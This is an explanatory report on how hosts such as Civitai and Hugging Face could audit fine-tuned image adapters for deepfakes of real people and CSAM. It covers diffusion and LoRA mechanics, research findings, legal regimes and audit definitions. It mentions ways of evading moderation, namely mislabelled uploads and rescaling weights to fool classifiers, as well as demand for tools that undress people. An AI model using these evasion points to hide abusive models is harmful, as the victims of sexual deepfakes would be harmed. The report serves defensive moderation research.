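# Auditing fine-tuned text-to-image models for unwanted concepts before they are shared

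## How image models are fine-tuned and shared

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies only let people use their models through a website, while others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and alter them. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion in 2022 and Black Forest Labs with FLUX in 2024. People usually alter such a model, called the base model, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of images until it can draw something specific, such as a particular dog, a cartoon character or an illustrator's style. Many then upload the result to a host, a platform such as Civitai or Hugging Face that stores models and lets others download them.

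Some of these fine-tuned models generate content that a host does not want to distribute, such as images of real people who never agreed to it, and the uploader may not mention this. A concept audit tests whether a fine-tuned model has learned to generate a given target concept. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem under that name. Most of the quantities that an auditor can measure come directly from how these models learn, so we describe that first.

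### Training on noise

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it learns to draw by learning to clean up noisy pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe. Take a training image x₀. Pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, draw an array of random noise ε the same size as the image, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

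Here ᾱₜ is a number fixed in advance for each step, close to 1 at the start and close to 0 at the end. Under the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the picture enters the mixture with a weight of almost exactly 1 at step 1, about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, by which point the mixture looks like pure static. The network receives xₜ and the step number, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Since the training program drew the noise itself, it can check the answer:

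denoising error = ‖ε̂ − ε‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two arrays. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce this error, using new images, steps and noise each time.

Estimating the noise also gives an estimate of the picture, because xₜ and ε determine x₀ through the mixing formula. A network can do this well only for kinds of image whose regularities it learned in training. Its denoising error on a photograph is therefore evidence of whether it has learned pictures like that one, though only rough evidence, because busy, textured photographs are harder for any model to denoise than plain ones. Measuring the error takes little compute, since it requires one pass through the network on an existing image with added noise and doesn't involve generating a new picture.

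To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise at the largest t, removes a little of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats with the next lower t until it reaches 1. Ho and colleagues found that large features appear first and details last. In one test with a model of celebrity faces, they saved the partly denoised image at various steps and had the model complete each saved version several times. Completions from a small t differed only in fine detail, while completions from a large t shared only broad features. Current software skips most of the thousand steps. Civitai's developer documentation page *Flux 1 LoRA training* gives 20 to 28 steps for one version of FLUX and four for a faster one.

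Stable Diffusion adds a compression step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that training the strongest models on full-size pixels took hundreds of GPU days, and that much of that computation went into detail nobody can see. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other restores the image. If each side shrinks by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. All noising and denoising then happens on latents, with the same formula and the same error, and the second network turns the finished latent back into an image in a single pass. An auditor who wants the denoising error of a photograph therefore has to compress it first.

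### How the prompt steers the picture

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). In Stable Diffusion these enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers. At such a layer every position in the latent image produces a query vector, and every token produces a key vector and a value vector. Three learned matrices do the converting. The layer then computes

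Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores every image position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", a position where an ear is forming can draw mostly on "dog", and one near the bottom edge mostly on "beach".

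Self-attention uses the same formula, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image, so the prompt plays no direct part. Positions in the image exchange information, which helps the left ear match the right, for example. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) summarises earlier research, which found that cross-attention mainly reflects the meaning of the prompt and self-attention mainly reflects the spatial structure of the picture.

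The network also works with an empty prompt, and ordinary image generation relies on this. At each step the software makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(empty) + η · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty))

The guidance scale η is larger than 1. Raising it makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, at the cost of variety.

The description so far applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, whose denoising network is a U-Net. *oboro* (2025) explains in its review of image architectures that a U-Net shrinks its input in stages and then expands it again, and that mainstream models used one until about 2023. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, could replace the U-Net, and that picture quality rose with the amount of computation in the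 network. FLUX is one of these newer transformer models. Some of the newer models have no separate cross-attention layers. In the MMDiT variant, which *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) outlines, image and text have their own weights and are combined in one joint attention step. The training target can also differ. RunComfy's *FLUX.2 [dev] LoRA Training Guide with Ostris AI Toolkit*, a vendor's tutorial, describes FLUX.2 as a rectified-flow transformer. Models of that type estimate the direction of the straight line between picture and noise, so an auditor has to redefine the denoising error before measuring it on them.

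These differences matter because people now make adapters for several base models. Liu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular base model on Civitai in May 2025, with 31% of the adapters there. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on models that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), describes a later collection of 63,288 image adapters of all kinds from a large, unnamed host. Of the adapters whose base model could be identified, 68.7% were for FLUX, 18.5% for SDXL and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An audit that depends on a U-Net would have missed the FLUX adapters, which were more than two thirds of that group. The two samples may well come from different platforms, so the difference between them does not measure a trend.

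### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces another file of about 5 GB. Most people who share fine-tuned models use a lighter method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. They left each weight matrix W frozen and trained only a correction to it, which they forced into the form of a product of two thin matrices:

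W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the user sets to a small value.

A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 16, B holds 768 × 16 = 12,288 numbers and A holds the same, for a total of 24,576, about 4% of the original. The rank-16 adapters that Liu and colleagues trained for the whole of Stable Diffusion 1.5 hold 5,984,256 numbers each, or about 12 MB at two bytes per number. Doubling the rank doubles the size, which agrees well with Yuan and colleagues' figure of about 25 MB for rank 32, one two-hundredth of the full model. Files can be much larger. Hugging Face's training guide, *LoRA*, gives a size of a few hundred megabytes, presumably for larger base models or higher ranks.

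The small rank limits what an adapter can do. Each unit of rank responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one fixed direction to the layer's output. A rank-16 adapter makes sixteen such additions per matrix, which is evidently enough for a face or a style. Adapters are also convenient to audit. Training starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model, and every later difference between them comes from the fine-tuning. What the adapter has learned is stored in a small file, separate from the base model.

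A user can also merge the correction BA into the base weights W, as Hu and colleagues recommend for speed, and share the merged model. Anyone who knows which base model was used and has a copy of it can then recover the correction by subtracting the base weights from the merged ones.

Adapters also vary in rank and in which layers they alter. Among those whose settings Africa and colleagues could read, rank 16 was the most common (47.4%), followed by rank 4 (17.5%) and rank 32 (14.8%). Most (64.2%) altered both the attention layers and the feed-forward or projection layers, which do much of the remaining processing, while 13.1% altered only attention and 20.5% altered only the feed-forward or projection layers. An audit of attention weights would have little or nothing to examine in that last group.

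### From twenty photographs to an upload

Suppose someone owns a green enamel teapot and wants FLUX to generate pictures of it in new settings. She takes twenty photographs of it from several angles and against different backgrounds. Twenty is enough, because Liu and colleagues put the usual minimum for training an adapter at 10 to 20 images, and some methods work with fewer.

Each photograph needs a caption because the model trains on images paired with text. Captioning software can write these. She starts every caption with the same made-up token, as in "TOK teapot on a kitchen table" and "TOK teapot on a garden wall". TOK is the trigger word, which she will later use in prompts to generate images of the teapot.

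The practice of tying a new subject to a rare identifier goes back to *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned models on three to five pictures of a subject and labelled every picture in the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is the identifier. Ordinary English words such as "special" worked badly as identifiers because the model first had to detach them from their existing meaning. Random strings of letters were often no better, because the tokenizer may split them into single letters that already have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore looked up short tokens that are in the text encoder's vocabulary but rarely occur. The class noun, "dog", let the model draw on what it had already learned about dogs. With a wrong noun or none, training took longer and the results were worse.

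They also found that a model fine-tuned on one dog tends to lose the ability to draw other dogs. To prevent this, they trained it on pictures of that dog together with about a thousand pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model. This technique, called prior preservation, keeps the model's output ordinary when the prompt doesn't include the identifier.

The teapot's owner can now train the adapter. The example settings in Civitai's documentation are 2,000 steps at rank 16, with one image per step, so each of her twenty photographs is used about a hundred times. At every step the software compresses a photograph to a latent, adds noise at a random t, has the network estimate the noise with the caption as prompt, computes the denoising error, and adjusts A and B to reduce it. The background varies between a kitchen table, a garden wall and other settings, but the teapot is in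 every picture and "TOK teapot" is in every caption, so the adapter learns to associate the two.

A run of this length takes 10 to 30 minutes on Civitai's service. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), a study of adapters that depict real people, reports that training one at home requires as few as 20 images, 24 GB of graphics memory and about 15 minutes. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune FLUX with peak memory below about 10 GB.

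The formula W′ = W + BA adds the same numbers to the weights for every prompt, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger word. A prompt for "a teapot" may produce the green teapot, a different one, or a blend of the two, depending on the captions, the length of training and whether the owner used prior preservation. Someone who tests the adapter without knowing about TOK may therefore see nothing unusual.

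The output is a single file. Hugging Face's training script names it pytorch_lora_weights.safetensors and can send it straight to the company's site. Safetensors is a format for storing weights that, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) explains, avoids a danger of older files, which could run hidden code when a user loaded them. Once the upload is complete, the host typically has:

- the weights, that is, the matrices A and B for each layer the adapter alters, often with a header that contains some of the training settings;
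- the name of the base model, without which the file is of no use to anyone;
- a title, a description and tags, all in the uploader's words, and with luck the trigger word, for which Civitai's *SDXL & SD1 LoRA training* provides a field in its training form;
- perhaps a few sample images, which the uploader chose.

Uploaders vary greatly in how much of the description they fill in and how truthfully. Liu and colleagues found that they rarely share the training data, which here would be the twenty photographs and their captions. A host does receive the images when people train on its own service. Civitai's service takes them as a zip file, and its documentation lists a rejected dataset among the possible errors. But an adapter trained at home arrives without its pictures. The host can load it onto the base model and compare the results with those of the base model alone, or read the numbers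 in the file directly. To compare denoising errors on teapots, it has to find its own photographs of the teapot.

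## Why hosts need to check a model before publishing it

Most of the evidence on unwanted fine-tuned models concerns what are often called deepfake models, which generate images of real people. They can produce ordinary portraits, but the main worry is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of an identifiable person who never agreed to them. Men often use such pictures to blackmail and harass the women and girls they depict. Civitai and Hugging Face have mostly acted against these models after publishing them, and the results are the best available evidence on whether hosts should check models before publication.

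### How many models depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted deepfake models using the names, tags, descriptions and download figures that hosts publish with each file. They generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm. On Civitai they relied on the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders choose themselves and which, on a first inspection, appeared almost only on models of identifiable people. By December 2024, 34,439 models had this tag, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Uploads were still rising, with a clear jump in August 2024, when FLUX came out, and almost 2,400 new models in December alone.

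Counting tags is accurate only if models are tagged correctly, so Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand. These came from both hosts, had Stable Diffusion or FLUX in their names, and had a minimum number of downloads. About 2,080 were evidently meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women, judging by their names. These deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the FLUX models. Among FLUX adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, the share was 44%.

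The "celebrity" tag was applied loosely. More than a thousand of the tagged models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Almost anyone with photographs online is a possible target, because training reportedly needs only 20 images and 15 minutes. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and a video tutorial and did not train a model themselves, but Civitai's own estimate of the training time is similar. Some of the most popular models used about 200 images.

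The study provides much less evidence about how many of these models people use to make sexual images. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the tag "nude". In the hand-labelled set, about one in eight deepfake models also counted as sexual, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. Metadata can't establish the true share of models that people use for sexual images, which could be far higher.

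Most of the models of real people on Civitai didn't break its rules at the time. The policy covered the pictures on the site, including the samples that advertise a model, but did not forbid a model of a real person as such. An uploader who chose decent sample pictures therefore kept to the letter of the rules. The models were usually named after the person they depicted, so a host that wanted to remove them could have found them by tag, and a concept audit would have added little in 2024.

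### Removing models after publication

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files, and that users organised on Discord to save copies. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had collected data from the site, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. By July 2025 more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

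That is at least about one in ten, since people were still uploading copies when the article appeared and may have used other sites too. The ban probably still made these models much harder to find on the large hosts, but it also gave uploaders a reason to hide what their models depict. On Hugging Face, the copies had names such as "Test model", and nothing on their pages identified the people depicted. While real-person models were allowed, uploaders labelled them accurately to attract downloads. Once a host bans them, an accurate label gets the model deleted, so the host has to examine the model itself.

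Hosts can detect exact copies of deleted models with less work by comparing file hashes. Civitai identifies every file by its SHA-256 hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included these hashes. Hugging Face could have compared new uploads with such a list. But changing a single byte of a file changes its hash completely, so this method misses altered copies. It also misses newly trained adapters, because their hashes are not yet on any list.

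Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to some of the models. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company then removed some but not all of them, and did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material. A spokeswoman said its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report more. She didn't say whether the company was searching for such models on its own.

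In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that a single user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making sexual deepfakes of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the previous year's investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. The new adapters' file names showed that they were made for a base model that people mainly use to generate pornography. Better detection methods help only if hosts check uploads, and in this case checking the file names would have been enough to prompt a closer look.

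Even if a host removes a model promptly, it can only stop further downloads from its own page, not delete the copies people already have. Hawkins and colleagues' totals give an average of about 430 downloads per "Celebrity" model. The hundred most popular models account for roughly 1.4 million downloads, or a tenth of the total, and the others still average about 390 each. Each downloaded copy works without an internet connection, can produce any number of pictures, and can be uploaded elsewhere, as happened with the Civitai files. If a host refuses a model at upload, the only copies are those that the uploader already has or has shared by other means.

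There is some evidence that hosts can catch harmful models before publishing them. Hawkins and colleagues cite an update in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing another five to ten such models a month. They also found no models on the site openly designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. These signs are encouraging, but they don't show how well the checks work. Civitai reported the first figures itself, nobody can count the models it failed to notice, and a search of names and descriptions would miss a harmful model with a harmless label.

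### Filtering pictures as people generate them

Once people can download a model and run it themselves, its host can't rely on filters to stop unwanted pictures, because the prompts and pictures don't pass through the host's systems. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can see both, and they filter with some success. Stable Diffusion, an open model, comes with a safety checker that examines the finished picture and reports an error if it looks sexually explicit, but the checker is a separate program and not part of the weights. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own machine can run it without restrictions.

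Hugging Face's Spaces lie between the two. A Space is a small web application that runs a model for visitors in the browser, often on Hugging Face's own hardware, where visitors couldn't remove a filter. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a three-part report published in July by the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how many Spaces have such a filter.

In the first, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task and used a language model to read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. In the second, they gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces a plain six-word instruction to undress a person in a photograph, and seven of the nine did so. The photograph was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone.

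In the third part, Bouchaud and Semenzin measured demand by setting up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% of these as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its judgements by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

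Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is debatable, since people whose requests fail may reword them and try again, and removing duplicates wouldn't catch every reworded request. Visitors to an unknown Space may also differ from users of the popular ones. Still, the finding that many people come to these tools for this purpose doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

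WIRED magazine covered the report, but Hugging Face did not answer many of the magazine's questions about moderation. The company's position is known mainly from a letter that Senator Margaret Wood Hassan sent to its chief executive on 30 July 2026 (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She first asked what review the company had applied before a Space became publicly accessible. In France, the high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the report's findings to the European Commission and two French authorities (Clubic, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026).

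Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes in and out. A single filter would not fit all of the platform's 1.5 million Spaces, because each has its own code, so the company's objection has some merit. The objection is much weaker against testing a Space before or shortly after it opens. On 5 August 2026, the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that tests whether an application can generate intimate images of this kind. The group ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces, and it automatically identified some that could.

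The same questions have since come up about other kinds of model. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones remained. In July, more than 6,500 models on the platform had tags indicating that someone had removed their safety training.

### What checking uploads cannot do

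One host's check does not bind other hosts, and the Civitai files show how quickly models can move between them. People can also share adapters in private groups or train their own at home, so a host that audits every upload will not stop a determined person with a graphics card.

A ban may still stop a good deal of casual use, because a few people supply models to many others. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and that one account had uploaded 975 of them. Everyone else only had to search and click. Someone who has to find a private group, or collect photographs and train an adapter, is less likely to bother. The size of this effect is unknown, since none of these studies measured how many abusive pictures a ban prevents. Because so few accounts supply the models, a host could also take an easier step that Hawkins and colleagues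 recommend, which is to ban the accounts that upload the most. Once the labels have become useless, the host can use an audit to identify those accounts.

A second difficulty is that some models of real people are legitimate. An actor may want an adapter of her own face, and a satirist may want one of a head of state. 404 Media noted that two of the models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to satirize. An audit can establish that a model draws a certain person, but not whether that person agreed. A host needs documents for that, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts demand evidence of consent before publishing such a model.

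Hosts also need to decide what their rules are. Hawkins and colleagues reported that Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and concluded that all the deepfake models they found there probably broke this rule. 404 Media read the policy a few months later and found nothing in it that explicitly forbids models of real people. If careful readers disagree about whether a model is allowed, a host can't decide whether to publish it from an accurate audit of its images alone. The decision is clear for CSAM, because neither consent nor parody can justify a model made to produce it.

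The third limit, which comes from the AI Forensics experiments, is that auditing adapters does nothing about image editors. An editor needs no adapter for the victim, because the user supplies a photograph of her. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded, and most of the rest concerned ordinary people, some of whom may have been AI-generated. For someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, editing one picture is far more convenient than training an adapter on twenty. The ability to edit pictures this way may well come from the base model, in which case a check on what fine-tuning has added would not find it.

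Adapters are still worth checking because they can depict a person in scenes unlike any existing photograph, and they can supply content that the base model draws badly or not at all. The host is a practical place to check them because a public release on a large host starts with one upload, while many parties may handle the model afterwards. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) observes that the platform, the publisher of a model, the developer of an application and the company that runs it may all be different parties. Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models by July 2026, so the check has to be largely automatic.

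### What the law requires

Until recently, laws on sexual deepfakes mostly applied to the images and the people who spread them. Some newer laws also cover the person who makes a model or the host that distributes it, while others cover only the images.

**European Union.** An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content or CSAM, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026, that the ban applies from 2 December 2026, and that it targets the companies that develop such systems and the users who create the images. Its effect on hosts is much less certain. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relates the argument that a ban on "nudify" apps will miss the point because the tools are available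 upstream of the apps.

What the ban covers will depend largely on the word "system". The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. A Space that lets users digitally undress people in the browser easily counts as a system. A host could argue that the ban doesn't cover an adapter, because an adapter does nothing without its base model. That argument would be harder for anyone who combines the two in an application for the European market.

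Two other EU laws fill part of the gap. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexually explicit material of a person without consent and then making it available to the public. This applies to the image and whoever publishes it. The Digital Services Act applies to hosts, but mainly after content has been uploaded. It requires them to let people report illegal content and protects them from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they do. It also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users upload. The act therefore doesn't require a host in the EU to audit every model before publication, though the host may choose to.

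**United States.** The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with software. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This probably includes hosts that display users' images, such as Civitai. The act applies to images, so it covers an explicit sample on a model's page but not the model itself. A person who finds an adapter trained to depict her, with only clothed samples, has no right under this act to have it removed.

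**United Kingdom.** British law goes further than either, at least for CSAM. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator that someone has made or adapted for creating CSAM. This covers anyone who makes an adapter or keeps a copy, even if they never generate an image. "Supply" also seems broad enough to cover a host that knows what a file is for and continues to distribute it. In June 2026, creating or sharing sexual deepfakes of adults was illegal in the UK, but distributing the tools for making them was not. Transformer reported that Parliament had passed a ban on the tools, but it had not yet taken effect.

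The British offence is aimed at models that someone has "made or adapted" to produce illegal pictures, not at the many general image models that could produce them with enough effort. A host that wants to find the specialised models has to distinguish what fine-tuning taught a model to draw from what the model could be made to draw, and these need different tests.

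## What an audit asks and what counts as success

A woman who complains to a host about a fine-tuned model may want to know any of these things:

- Can the model draw her at all?
- Did fine-tuning teach it to draw her?
- Did the uploader train it on particular pictures, such as those from her Instagram account?
- Did the uploader intend it for misuse?

These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all of them is often yes. The invented cases below show how the answers can differ.

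| Case | Can it draw the concept? | Did fine-tuning teach it? | Did training use the pictures in question? | Is it meant for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A watercolour adapter for a base model that already draws a famous actor, whose agent asks about his face and his publicity photographs | Yes | No | No | No |
| An actress's adapter of her own face, trained on her own portraits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
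| An adapter of a cartoon character, trained on fan art, when the studio asks about its film stills | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An adapter that a man trained on a colleague's photographs to make fake nudes, but with too few steps to work | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The watercolour case is harder to judge when the person is famous. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, note that it is more likely that image models can draw public figures, because public datasets contain labelled pictures of them. If a model with an adapter loaded draws the famous actor, the auditor learns little about the adapter until she tries the same prompt on the base model. If it draws a private person, fine-tuning is almost certainly the reason.

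A host generally can't tell from the weights what a model is for. Someone who wanted to abuse the actress could train on the same portraits with the same settings and end up with practically the same file as hers. The purpose doesn't matter for CSAM, but for any other concept the host has to look for it in the description, the uploader's other models or a consent form.

### Two definitions

Yuan and colleagues define a concept by a small set of reference images, and count it as present if the model can generate recognisable pictures that match them. They chose this definition because there is no agreed list of concepts, and the word can mean anything from "Disney characters" to "Mickey Mouse". Their own tests included individual celebrities, the full cast of a cartoon and classes of object from video games. The definition is practical for a host, which can audit for anything a complainant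 can supply pictures of. But the audit then depends heavily on which pictures are chosen, because ten stills of Mickey Mouse could stand for Mickey, for old Disney cartoons or for cartoon mice.

The definition also depends on the word "recognisable". Bariach and colleagues reviewed court cases about likeness going back to 1858 and concluded that a consensus of viewers defines a likeness, not any objective trait. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible, and the court left the jury to decide whether he was identifiable. An auditor with reference pictures of his face would probably have missed that likeness.

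By the literal definition, a concept is present if the model can draw it. Yuan and colleagues' method compares the fine-tuned model's denoising errors with those of its base model, so it responds to what fine-tuning changed. For a private person, both tests give the same answer. For the famous actor and the watercolour adapter, the concept is present by the definition, but the comparison would probably show nothing unusual. The controlled experiments suggest that Yuan and colleagues meant the narrower question of whether fine-tuning taught the model the concept. Their examples of concepts a model had not learned were pictures from the same category, which for a celebrity model meant other celebrities, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 can presumably draw some of those people already. A host will usually prefer the narrower question too, since refusing an adapter doesn't change what its base model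 can draw.

Yuan and colleagues leave out models deliberately trained to evade an audit, though they did test some with misleading trigger words. They also consider only one adapter at a time, while users often load several together. Defining concepts by example leaves another gap because the auditor has to know whom to look for. A host can keep reference pictures of a thousand celebrities but has none of a student whose classmate has just trained an adapter on her.

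*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, argues that harmful capability depends on how people will use an adapter and what a platform will tolerate, so it is not a property of the adapter alone. The researchers therefore limit the audit to detecting direct specialisation, meaning that someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on data from a harmful category. For a category c, they give each adapter Δ a label y(Δ), which is 1 if its maker trained it on data from c and 0 otherwise. The auditor has to predict this label from Δ and the base model's weights. Their method does so by measuring the model's internal responses to random noise.

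The label records how someone made the file, so it may not match what the file can do. The failed adapter in the last row of the table is labelled directly specialised even though it draws nothing. Suriyakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition misses harmful abilities that arise when people combine adapters, merge models or chain them in more complicated ways. The label is also all-or-nothing. An adapter trained on a thousand pictures, three of them from the harmful category, presumably gets the same label as one trained only on such pictures, though the first would be far harder to detect and might behave differently.

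To predict y, an auditor needs many labelled adapters from the same category. These exist for pornography but not for one particular student. Direct specialisation therefore suits routine checks of every upload against a few banned categories, while the definition by example suits audits for a person or character that someone has named.

### Three requirements for a test

Suriyakumar and colleagues also set three requirements for a test for direct specialisation. First, the auditor must compute everything from the adapter and the base model, without writing prompts, generating images or asking people to review them. Second, the test must scale, and they cite Civitai's report of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained in a single month. At 200,000 a month, an audit that took one minute per adapter would keep about five machines busy around the clock, and one that took twenty minutes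 would need more than ninety. Third, the test must reduce each adapter to a summary much smaller than the adapted model's full set of weights, so that a host can store and compare a large collection.

The remaining requirement, that the test should track content, is harder to meet. A classifier that separates harmful adapters from harmless ones may be detecting the content itself, but it may instead be relying on the habits of the people who train them, such as the rank or learning rate they choose, or on quirks of particular datasets, such as a house style or a typical camera angle. Only the content persists when someone trains on different pictures with different settings.

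Suriyakumar and colleagues studied about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai and found that those for adult sexual content had a median rank of 64, against 32 for the others, and a median learning rate twice as high. These settings tend to produce larger changes to the weights. A classifier given only the overall size of the change in each layer did about as well as one given a compressed version of the weights. Such a classifier could be right most of the time without detecting what the adapters draw. An uploader could defeat it by rescaling the numbers in the file, which can be done without changing the pictures.

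### What the auditor has and lacks

In both settings, the auditor has the adapter and its base model, but not the training pictures and usually not the trigger word. Yuan and colleagues collected the metadata of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most did not specify a trigger word. Some of the others listed tokens such as "ohwx" and "sks", which don't indicate what they generate.

The auditor's other materials depend on how the target concept is defined. To audit by example, she needs a few reference images of the concept and a hundred or so pictures of other things for comparison. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that this is impossible for CSAM, because holding the reference images would be unlawful. Instead of images, their approach needs adapters already identified as CSAM models, which are scarce. They worked with 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.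 The researchers never possessed the files, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them.

### Why some tests may not generate images

For most target concepts, an auditor is free to generate images and look at them. To check whether an adapter depicts a particular adult, for example, she can ask for a portrait in ordinary clothes. But testing for CSAM this way can itself be a crime. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, attempting to generate it is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

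Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who is allowed to access CSAM, train on it or generate it, mainly from a US perspective. The general public may do none of these. AI developers and the platforms that host models may use hashes of known images but, with narrow exceptions, may not access the images or train on them. Reporting hotlines may hold the material and train detection tools on it, but they may not generate it, so they can't test a model by prompting it. Only law enforcement is allowed to do all three, and Kale and colleagues note that it might lack the money or technical expertise.

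The people best able to run such tests are therefore mostly forbidden to run them. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test substitutes, known as proxy concepts, or avoid testing altogether. Proxies are of some use for a base model, where the worry is that it might combine things it learned separately, but they are of little use for an uploaded adapter, because how well it handles a harmless substitute is weak evidence about what its maker trained it on.

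US law on generated images is not fully settled. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without any real child, and in 2003 Congress responded with a narrower law that covers obscene images, among others. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts a US decision on AI-generated images with the stricter British position. I don't expect these disputes to give a host a safe way to test models.

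Federal law also covers sexual images made to look like an identifiable real child, and a tester can't know in advance whom an adapter will draw.

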